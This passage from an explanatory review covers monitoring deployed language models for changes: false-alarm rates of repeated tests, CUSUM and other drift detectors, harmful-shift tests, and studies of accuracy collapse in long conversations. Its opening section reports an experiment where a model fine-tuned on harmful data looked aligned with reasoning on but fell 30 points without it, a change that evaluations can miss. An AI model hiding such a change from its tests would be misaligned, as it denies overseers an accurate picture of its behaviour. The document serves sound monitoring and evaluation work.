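| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

At a harmful share of 75%, the reasoning model looked unaffected, but it fell 30 points when Kaplan switched its reasoning off. Readings of its internal activity had also moved 71% of the way to those of the fully harmful version.

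A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at 75% harmful, the fall was 20.9 points without any reasoning and 4.7 after 256 tokens of reasoning. The model did not seem to plan something harmful and then cover it up, because harmful reasoning came before an acceptable answer in fewer than 2% of cases. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let its original safety training take effect. The scale hid part of the change, because about 95% of answers were aligned with reasoning on, which left little room for small differences to show, but that can't account for 30 points.

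The smallest detectable shift is the change that a comparison would detect 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. On the 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions. Very low rates of bad behaviour are even harder to compare. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

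Kaplan tested two small models, but not updates by commercial providers or models that deliberately hide a change. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so at any model size where the result for reasoning holds, a model that passed its tests with reasoning on might behave differently in use.

### Repeating the test every day

LT, B3IT and Kaplan's question sets each compare two samples. The error rate of such a test applies to a single comparison, but a monitor repeats the comparison indefinitely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, a daily test raises a false alarm every 20 days on average, or 18 a year. The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 79%. Testing 53 endpoints daily would produce two or three false alarms a day on average.

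The tests aren't independent if they all use the same baseline sample. Suppose the baseline and each daily sample are the same size and the measurements follow a normal distribution. The daily 5% test then raises a false alarm about once every 180 days if the baseline happens to match the model's true average, but once every four or five days if the baseline is off by two standard errors. B3IT reduces this problem by taking 50 baseline answers for each prompt and three at each later test.

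B3IT also shows how much the decision rule affects false alarms. When two tokens are equally likely, three answers to a prompt agree by chance with probability 1/4. The simplest rule in the paper reports a change if any prompt no longer produces one of its recorded tokens. With five such prompts and three answers each, this rule would raise a false alarm in 76% of tests. Requiring the three answers to agree on all five prompts lowers the rate to 1 in 1,024, which is about one false alarm every three years with daily tests, or more than eight a year with hourly tests.

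A CUSUM can use the same daily answers more efficiently. For example, it can be designed to detect a partial change, after which one of the tied tokens appears 80% of the time. Three answers then agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52%. Each prompt whose three answers agree therefore adds log(0.52/0.25) = 0.73 to the sum, and any other prompt subtracts 0.45. By Lorden's result, a threshold of log 3,650 = 8.2 guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least 3,650 days, or ten years.

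| Daily rule | Mean time to false alarm | Average wait after a partial change | Wait after a tie breaks completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five prompts unanimous | 3 years | 26 days | 1 day |
| All five unanimous, four days running | 3 billion years | 1,400 years | 4 days |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 8.2 | at least 10 years | about 10 days | at most 3 days |

Waiting for four days in a row, much as the 23-day study did, nearly eliminates false alarms from random variation but makes partial changes almost undetectable. The CUSUM detects partial changes much better because it keeps the evidence from days when only three or four prompts agree.

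The CUSUM's false-alarm guarantee assumes that each prompt's two answers are equally likely. If every prompt splits 70:30 instead, three answers agree 37% of the time even when the model hasn't changed, and Siegmund's formula gives a mean time to false alarm of only about 70 days. The analyst can estimate each prompt's split from its 50 baseline answers and adjust the scores.

An e-detector, like the one that researchers tested on an AI scribe's update, needs only an upper limit. If the expected share of unanimous prompts is never above 40% before a change, whatever happened on earlier days, the analyst can bet against that limit. Let u be the share of unanimous prompts on a given day. With a stake of 2, the wealth factor is

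$$L=1+2\,(u-0.4)$$

The Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with a threshold of 3,650 then guarantees an average of at least ten years between false alarms. When every tie breaks completely, L is 2.2 each day and the alarm comes within ten days. The CUSUM takes three days, but it requires knowing the exact splits.

The same approach works for Kaplan's scores. One of the comparisons with reasoning had a smallest detectable shift of 3.2 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.14 points. If the share of aligned answers fell by 1.14 points and stayed there, a daily CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would take about 10 days to detect the drop. Separate daily tests with the same false alarm rate would take about 52 days.

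But these figures account only for randomness in the answers. Kaplan found that the unaltered model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. If moving the model to a different server lowered its score by 3 points, the CUSUM would raise an alarm in about three days, even though nobody had altered the model. An operator can reduce such alarms by collecting the baseline over several weeks and on as many servers as possible, so that the estimated standard deviation includes these differences. The monitor then takes longer to detect a real shift of the same size.

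## Detecting that an AI system is working outside familiar conditions

If a hospital moves an unaltered language model from its adult wards to its children's ward, the error rate may double. Tests such as B3IT would raise no alarm, because they detect changes in the model itself. To catch such a problem, the hospital has to monitor the model's inputs, outputs or accuracy. It must choose a quantity to chart, a baseline, a detector and a response to an alarm.

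### What to chart

Xie proposes reducing each interaction with a language model (the prompt, the answer and any feedback) to a single score, so that a detector can monitor a stream of numbers. Every score will miss some kinds of change.

| Quantity | What it can miss | What can cause a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the inputs from earlier ones | New correct answers to familiar questions | New inputs that the model handles well |
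| Error rate | Harm to a small group of users | A brief run of hard questions |
| The model's uncertainty | Confident mistakes | Hard questions that it still answers correctly |
| Frequency of actions, such as refusals | Mistakes made while acting as usual | A change in what users ask for |

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that a change in inputs need not do any harm. In one of its examples, a program sorts cases into two classes using a measurement that averages −2 in the first class and 2 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1. If the second class shrinks from 70% of cases to 30%, the inputs change so much that a detector monitoring them could raise an alarm after about 30 cases. But the best rule for the original mix still works well, as its error rate rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

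The mix matters more if the averages are −1 and 1, because the classes then overlap. If the second class grows from 25% to 75% of cases, the error rate rises from 13% to 26%. If it instead shrinks to 10%, the error rate falls to 9%. An input detector could respond to any of these shifts, but its alarm wouldn't show whether the program had become better or worse. For this reason, WATCH runs separate detectors on inputs and errors.

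The error rate measures harm directly, but calculating it requires knowing the correct answers, and an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 50% for a group that sends 5% of the requests. The overall rate rises only to 12%. By Lorden's formula, with a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 observations, detecting the overall rise takes about 4,400 requests. A detector that monitors only the affected group needs about 18 of its requests, which arrive within about 360 requests overall. However, the operator has to choose the groups in advance, and each additional group brings more false alarms.

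Actions are easier to count than errors. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested a signal based on actions, using 48 maths problems that were each revealed piece by piece over four to nine turns. Three models attempted every problem twice, once with their own earlier replies visible and once without. Keeping the replies lowered the share of correct final answers from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. The share also fell from 96% to 85% for Llama-4 Scout, but that drop could be due to chance.

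Mistral-7B often kept asking for more information after it had received everything. Before collecting the data, Şenol had defined a measure of this delay, which records how often a model asked for more when the same model without its old replies was ready to answer. The measure only modestly predicted which conversations would end with the model still waiting. It ranked a failing conversation above a successful one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap between the two versions at the last turn before the end did slightly better by itself, at 67%, so the measure mostly recorded failures that had already begun.

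### Uncertainty within a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran a CUSUM on a model's uncertainty as this text grew. After each reasoning step, they prompted the model for an answer and computed the average entropy of its tokens. The entropy of one token is

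$$H=-\sum_u p(u)\log p(u)$$

where p(u) is the probability of each possible token u. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06.

In Xu and colleagues' data, entropy stayed high at first and then dropped sharply. Accuracy was below 20% before the drop and above 60% after it. The drop came about a third of the way through easy problems and just over halfway through hard ones. They estimated the entropy distributions before and after the drop from 100 example problems, and used them to compute the log-likelihood ratios for the CUSUM. An alarm here is a good sign, because it means the model can probably stop reasoning.

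The table gives averages over three models and three sets of difficult maths and science questions. DEER stops at the first answer with high confidence, and Dynasor stops when answers repeat.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 64.3% | 13,814 |
| CUSUM | 63.1% | 12,413 |
| DEER | 59.8% | 12,558 |
| Dynasor | 58.7% | 12,608 |

The CUSUM lost much less accuracy than the other two methods for a similar saving. The saving averaged 10.1% across the three models, and the 11.1% given in the paper is the figure for only one of them. Xu and colleagues also used the final value of the CUSUM to weight votes among 64 attempts at the same problem. For one model, this raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points over a simple majority vote.

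Their main plot makes the drop look sharper than it may be in a typical chain of thought, because they lined up the chains at the point of steepest decline before averaging. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes independent observations, but successive steps share most of their text. Entropy has a more basic weakness as a monitor for unfamiliar conditions, because with an accuracy a little above 60%, nearly four in ten of the confident answers would be wrong.

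### Choosing a baseline

Whether conditions count as unfamiliar depends on the baseline. If a company tests a model on one hospital's patients and installs it in another hospital, the new patients may be unfamiliar from the first day. A baseline from the first hospital can reveal this, but one from the first month in the second hospital would show no change because it already consists of the new patients.

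An operator who knows what level of performance is acceptable can set an absolute limit, such as 80% accuracy, without a baseline sample. Some agents learn as they work, so their normal behaviour changes. Xie cites work on control charts for groups of agents in which a fixed baseline may be inadequate. A moving baseline adjusts to such agents, but it can also adjust to a change that the monitor should detect.

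### DDM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

Programmers who work with data streams often use detectors that set their own baselines. João Gama and colleagues published the drift detection method (DDM) in 2004 for classifiers that receive the correct answer after each prediction. If pᵢ is the share of errors in the first i predictions, its standard error is

$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

The drift detection method (DDM) stores the lowest error rate and standard error so far, p_min and s_min. According to the software documentation page *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM* from scikit-multiflow, it issues a warning when the current error rate plus its standard error, pᵢ + sᵢ, reaches p_min + 2s_min, and declares a change when that sum reaches p_min + 3s_min.

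Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 predictions and then rises to 20%. Ignoring random variation, DDM issues a warning after about 106 more predictions and declares a change after about 240. If the rise comes after 10,000 predictions, DDM takes about 640 to declare a change, because the longer record of good results dilutes the new errors. A CUSUM designed for this rise, with a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 predictions, needs about 210 in both cases. But the two methods don't have the same false alarm rate. DDM makes a new comparison after every prediction, so its limit of three standard errors is less strict than it would be for a single comparison.

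The Page–Hinkley test is a CUSUM that uses the average of all observations so far as its baseline. With allowance k and threshold h, it computes

$$m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(x_i-\bar{x}_i-k\bigr)$$

where x̄ᵢ is the average of the first i observations, and raises an alarm when m_t is at least h above its lowest value so far. It doesn't require a known mean, but like any running average, its baseline moves towards the new level after a change.

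Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which adjusts the amount of past data it uses. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN* describes the procedure. ADWIN keeps a window of recent observations, tries cutting it at different points and compares the averages on either side. If they differ by more than a limit, it declares a change and discards the older part. For values between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the limit is

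$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac12\Bigl(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\Bigr)\log\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\alpha}}$$

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts and α limits the probability of a false cut at each step. With α = 0.002 and 100 observations on each side, the averages must differ by 0.36. With 1,000 on each side, a difference of 0.12 is enough. A version that takes the variance into account can detect smaller differences when errors are rare, but ADWIN still needs long streams to find moderate changes. It also looks for changes in both directions, so an improvement in the error rate can trigger it.

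### Alarms only for harmful changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that raises an alarm only if the error rate rises by more than a tolerance ε. They first use labelled examples from before deployment to compute an upper confidence limit U for the baseline error rate. After each new labelled example, they compute a lower confidence limit L_t for the average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm comes when

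$$L_t>U+\varepsilon$$

The lower limits hold at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check after every example. If the average error rate never exceeds the baseline by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm stays below a level the operator chooses. This holds even if the data drift, as long as the observations are independent.

In the example with overlapping classes, the baseline error rate is 13%. With 1,000 labelled examples, U is about 2.5 points higher, and adding a tolerance of 5 points to U puts the alarm level at about 20%. A rise to 19% exceeds the tolerance, but the test probably won't detect it without a larger baseline sample.

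Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Shifting and distorting the position of the digits consistently caused an alarm, but blurring them or drawing a zigzag over them did not. A person would probably find the shifted digits the easiest to read, so an operator judging the images by eye would probably have worried about the wrong ones.

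The average error rate since monitoring began can be slow to reflect a late change. If the error rate rises by 10 percentage points after 1,000 examples, the average takes another 1,000 to rise by 5. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that starting a new test at every observation, as Lorden did, turns the method into a change-point detector with a guaranteed minimum mean time to false alarm.

The test needs correct answers, which are often expensive to obtain. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) estimates errors without them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that the 2024 method's guarantee requires assumptions about the deployed model that are hard to verify. Their own method combines a few correct answers with many grades from another model, the judge.

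Suppose an automated judge marks 20% of 300 answers as wrong. People check another 20 answers and find 30% wrong, but the judge marks only 20% of those same 20 answers as wrong. The judge's error rate for the checked answers is 10 percentage points too low, so we add 10 points to its figure for the 300 answers, which gives a corrected estimate of 30%. This correction is right on average however bad the judge is, but a better judge makes the estimate less variable, so the detector can raise an alarm sooner.

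The researchers tested the method on a small language model answering questions from several public benchmarks, and gave the model harder questions from step 200. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The new method, with one checked answer and 15 others per step, raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test on the checked answers alone. It raised the alarm at step 450 when GPT-4.1 was the judge and the weight on its marks adapted to their recent accuracy. The saving in human labels is modest, and even the fastest version took 250 steps from the change to the alarm. The default settings also allowed a 25% probability of ever raising a false alarm, which would be high for a monitor meant to run for years.

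### Responding to an alarm

Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspending a feature as possible responses. Handing a case to a person is easy to reverse, so it can follow a fairly weak signal. Retraining takes longer and needs data from the new conditions. DDM retrains on all the examples since the warning. In the example with 1,000 stable predictions, there are only about 134 of these, which may be too few.

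Resetting the baseline is easy, but it can cause the monitor to treat bad performance as normal. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15% and the operator resets the baseline after the alarm, a tolerance of 5 percentage points then allows an error rate of 20%. An absolute limit on the error rate caps how much repeated resets can allow it to rise.

An agent can also respond to a change without raising an alarm. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (Mellor and Shapiro, 2013) studied agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown chances of success. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a plausible success rate for each option from its posterior distribution, then takes the option with the highest draw. Mellor and Shapiro's agent first draws a run length from the Bayesian online method and ignores results from before that run.

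Suppose option A has succeeded in 80 of its last 100 trials and option B in 3 of 10. If there is a 50% probability that everything has just changed, the agent ignores the old results half the time and is then equally likely to choose either option, so it tries B on about a quarter of its turns. Evidence of a change makes the agent explore more, and if nothing has changed, it makes only a few poor choices.

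In simulations with a million choices, where all success rates changed about once every 10,000 choices, this agent made 5,900 poor choices on average. A method that gradually discounts old results made 15,500, and a standard method that never discounts them made 178,300. When the agent had to learn the hazard (the probability of a change at each step) from the data, it still made only 6,700. But in a web-content competition with periodic changes, the agent made 67,200 poor choices, almost twice the winner's 34,700. A version that updated only the chosen option made 35,800.

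The results on real data are harder to interpret. The best version had lower regret than the standard method on clicks from Yahoo's front page, but the difference was only about 1.6 standard errors. For exchange rates, the agent predicted whether a rate would be higher or lower 100 steps later. It made about 350,000 errors, compared with more than 600,000 for each of the two competitors. However, successive predictions covered almost the same period, and the paper describes no delay before the agent learned each result. Much of its success may therefore have come from information that a real trader would not yet have had.

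Later systems also act on suspected changes. In work by Siemensma and colleagues, simulated robots discard their old estimate when a CUSUM raises an alarm. ERGO, which Khalid and colleagues published in 2025, rebuilds a language model's prompt when the entropy of the model's tokens jumps.

### A decline over 100 turns

Şenol's second experiment shows how these choices can fail together. In each 100-turn conversation, a model had to track a budget, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project milestones. For example, the model might learn in one turn that a warehouse had received 40 crates of a part, and in the next have to say how many the warehouse now held. A solver computed the correct answer at every turn.

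Şenol set the difficulty separately for each of three models before the main test. In some conversations the questions stayed equally hard, and in others they became harder or easier at scheduled turns. Each model went through 30 conversations twice, once with the full transcript in view and once with only the current turn and the solver's correct summary of the situation.

| Model | Accuracy, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Turns 21–100, with the correct summary |
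|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

In conversations whose questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the transcript and 82% to 86% with the summary, so harder questions can't explain the decline.

An operator who didn't know the correct answers would have seen little sign of trouble. Şenol sampled three answers per turn from GPT-4o-mini and scored their quality on several measures, each between 0 and 1.

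| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability: similar wording across the three samples | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Consistency: agreement among their final answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence: no contradictions between successive reasoning steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Stability rose while accuracy fell sharply. Consistency fell slowly overall but rose between turns 6 and 15, when accuracy halved. Şenol's explanation is that a model with a wrong figure for the stock can reason from it coherently and repeatedly. Stability and consistency measure how well the answers fit together, so wrong answers can score highly.

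Şenol then ran CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, Roberts's weighted average, DDM and ADWIN on averages over 20 turns. The conversations with constant difficulty were meant to supply the baseline, with a target of at most 5% false alarms. But accuracy collapsed in those conversations too, starting at the first turn, before a detector could learn what was normal. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that met the target. On the other measures, the detectors caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

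The collapse in accuracy was large enough to detect with a suitable baseline. If an operator knew from separate tests that accuracy should be about 60%, and could check every answer, they could use a CUSUM designed to detect a fall to 10%, with a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 turns. By Lorden's formula, it would detect the drop about 13 answers after accuracy fell that far. In practice, nobody checks every answer, and the measures that don't require checking answers barely moved.

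The correct summaries removed the collapse and left only the scheduled changes in difficulty. Even then, a CUSUM on accuracy detected only 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A rule based on coherence flagged 11 of the 18 changing conversations for Llama, but also 6 of the 12 unchanging ones. For Gemma, it flagged 16 of the changing conversations and 3 of the unchanging ones.

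The monitor failed partly because its design prevented any alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on individual turns, with turns 1 to 30 as its baseline. On accuracy, it detected 13 of 18 changes for GPT-4o-mini, with no false alarms in the 12 unchanging conversations, and 14 of 18 for Llama-3 70B, with false alarms in 3 of the 12. On coherence, it detected only 5 of 18 for each model. A programming error initially kept ADWIN from raising any alarms, but correcting it did not change the conclusions.

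### The smallest drop that a conversation can reveal

A single conversation also contains too little evidence to detect small changes. Suppose a monitor averages the last W turns of m conversations, giving n = mW answers, each right or wrong. Assume the answers are independent and that accuracy is p₀ before a change and p₁ = p₀ − d after it. The average is then roughly normal, with standard deviation σ₀/√n before the change and σ₁/√n after it, where σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

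To keep the probability of a false alarm at α, the monitor must place its alarm level at

$$k=p_0-z_{1-\alpha}\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt n}$$

where z_q is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. To detect the drop with probability β, the new average must be far enough below that level:

$$p_1+z_\beta\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt n}\le k$$

Substituting k and rearranging gives Şenol's bound:

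$$d\;\ge\;\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0+z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

With a baseline accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 turns from one conversation, the standard deviation of per-turn correctness is 0.40 before the drop (σ₀) and about 0.50 after it (σ₁). At a 5% false-alarm probability, the smallest drop that can be detected with 80% probability is therefore (1.645 × 0.40 + 0.842 × 0.50)/√20 ≈ 0.24, which means accuracy would have to fall from 80% to 56%.

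| Conversations pooled | Smallest detectable drop, one check | Same, 67 checks with 5% false alarms in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The last column divides the 5% equally among the checks from turn 34 to turn 100. Correlated answers would make all these figures larger. The bound applies only to a limit on the window average, so Şenol also simulated the detectors. One conversation was enough to detect drops of about 0.5 within 33 turns, while six pooled conversations were enough for drops of 0.2 and 18 for drops of 0.1. The scheduled changes had lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3, so most were too small to detect in one conversation.

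On the real answers, pooling six conversations also let a CUSUM on accuracy detect the changes in all three scenarios for both Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. But Şenol had only two pooled streams without a change for each model, and one of the four raised a false alarm. Even for the model with no false alarms in its two streams, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level.

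These results fit the more successful studies. The monitors that detected an AI scribe's update used clinicians' edits to many patients' notes, and Zhang and colleagues' monitor collected checked answers over hundreds of steps. The scribe study is better evidence of how monitors perform in real use, because its notes came from a working clinic, whereas Zhang and colleagues introduced the harder questions themselves. Neither study tested whether a monitor could detect a failure in time to correct it within a single conversation.

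The failures Şenol found may not occur in stronger models or on other tasks. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3 70B date from 2024, and a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, made too few errors to study, even on the hardest questions available. All the tasks required exact bookkeeping. Only GPT-4o-mini had complete data for stability and consistency, and Şenol did not test token entropy or how much repeated answers varied in meaning. The comparison with correct summaries doesn't separate the effect of a long transcript from the effect of the model's earlier mistakes.

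The most effective response in the experiment was replacing the transcript with a correct summary, which needed no alarm. It raised average accuracy by 52 to 59 percentage points, and at turn 100 it shortened the prompt from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. An operator can do this from the first turn if ordinary software can keep the record, as it can for a budget or a warehouse. A summary written by the language model would probably help less, because it could contain the same mistakes.
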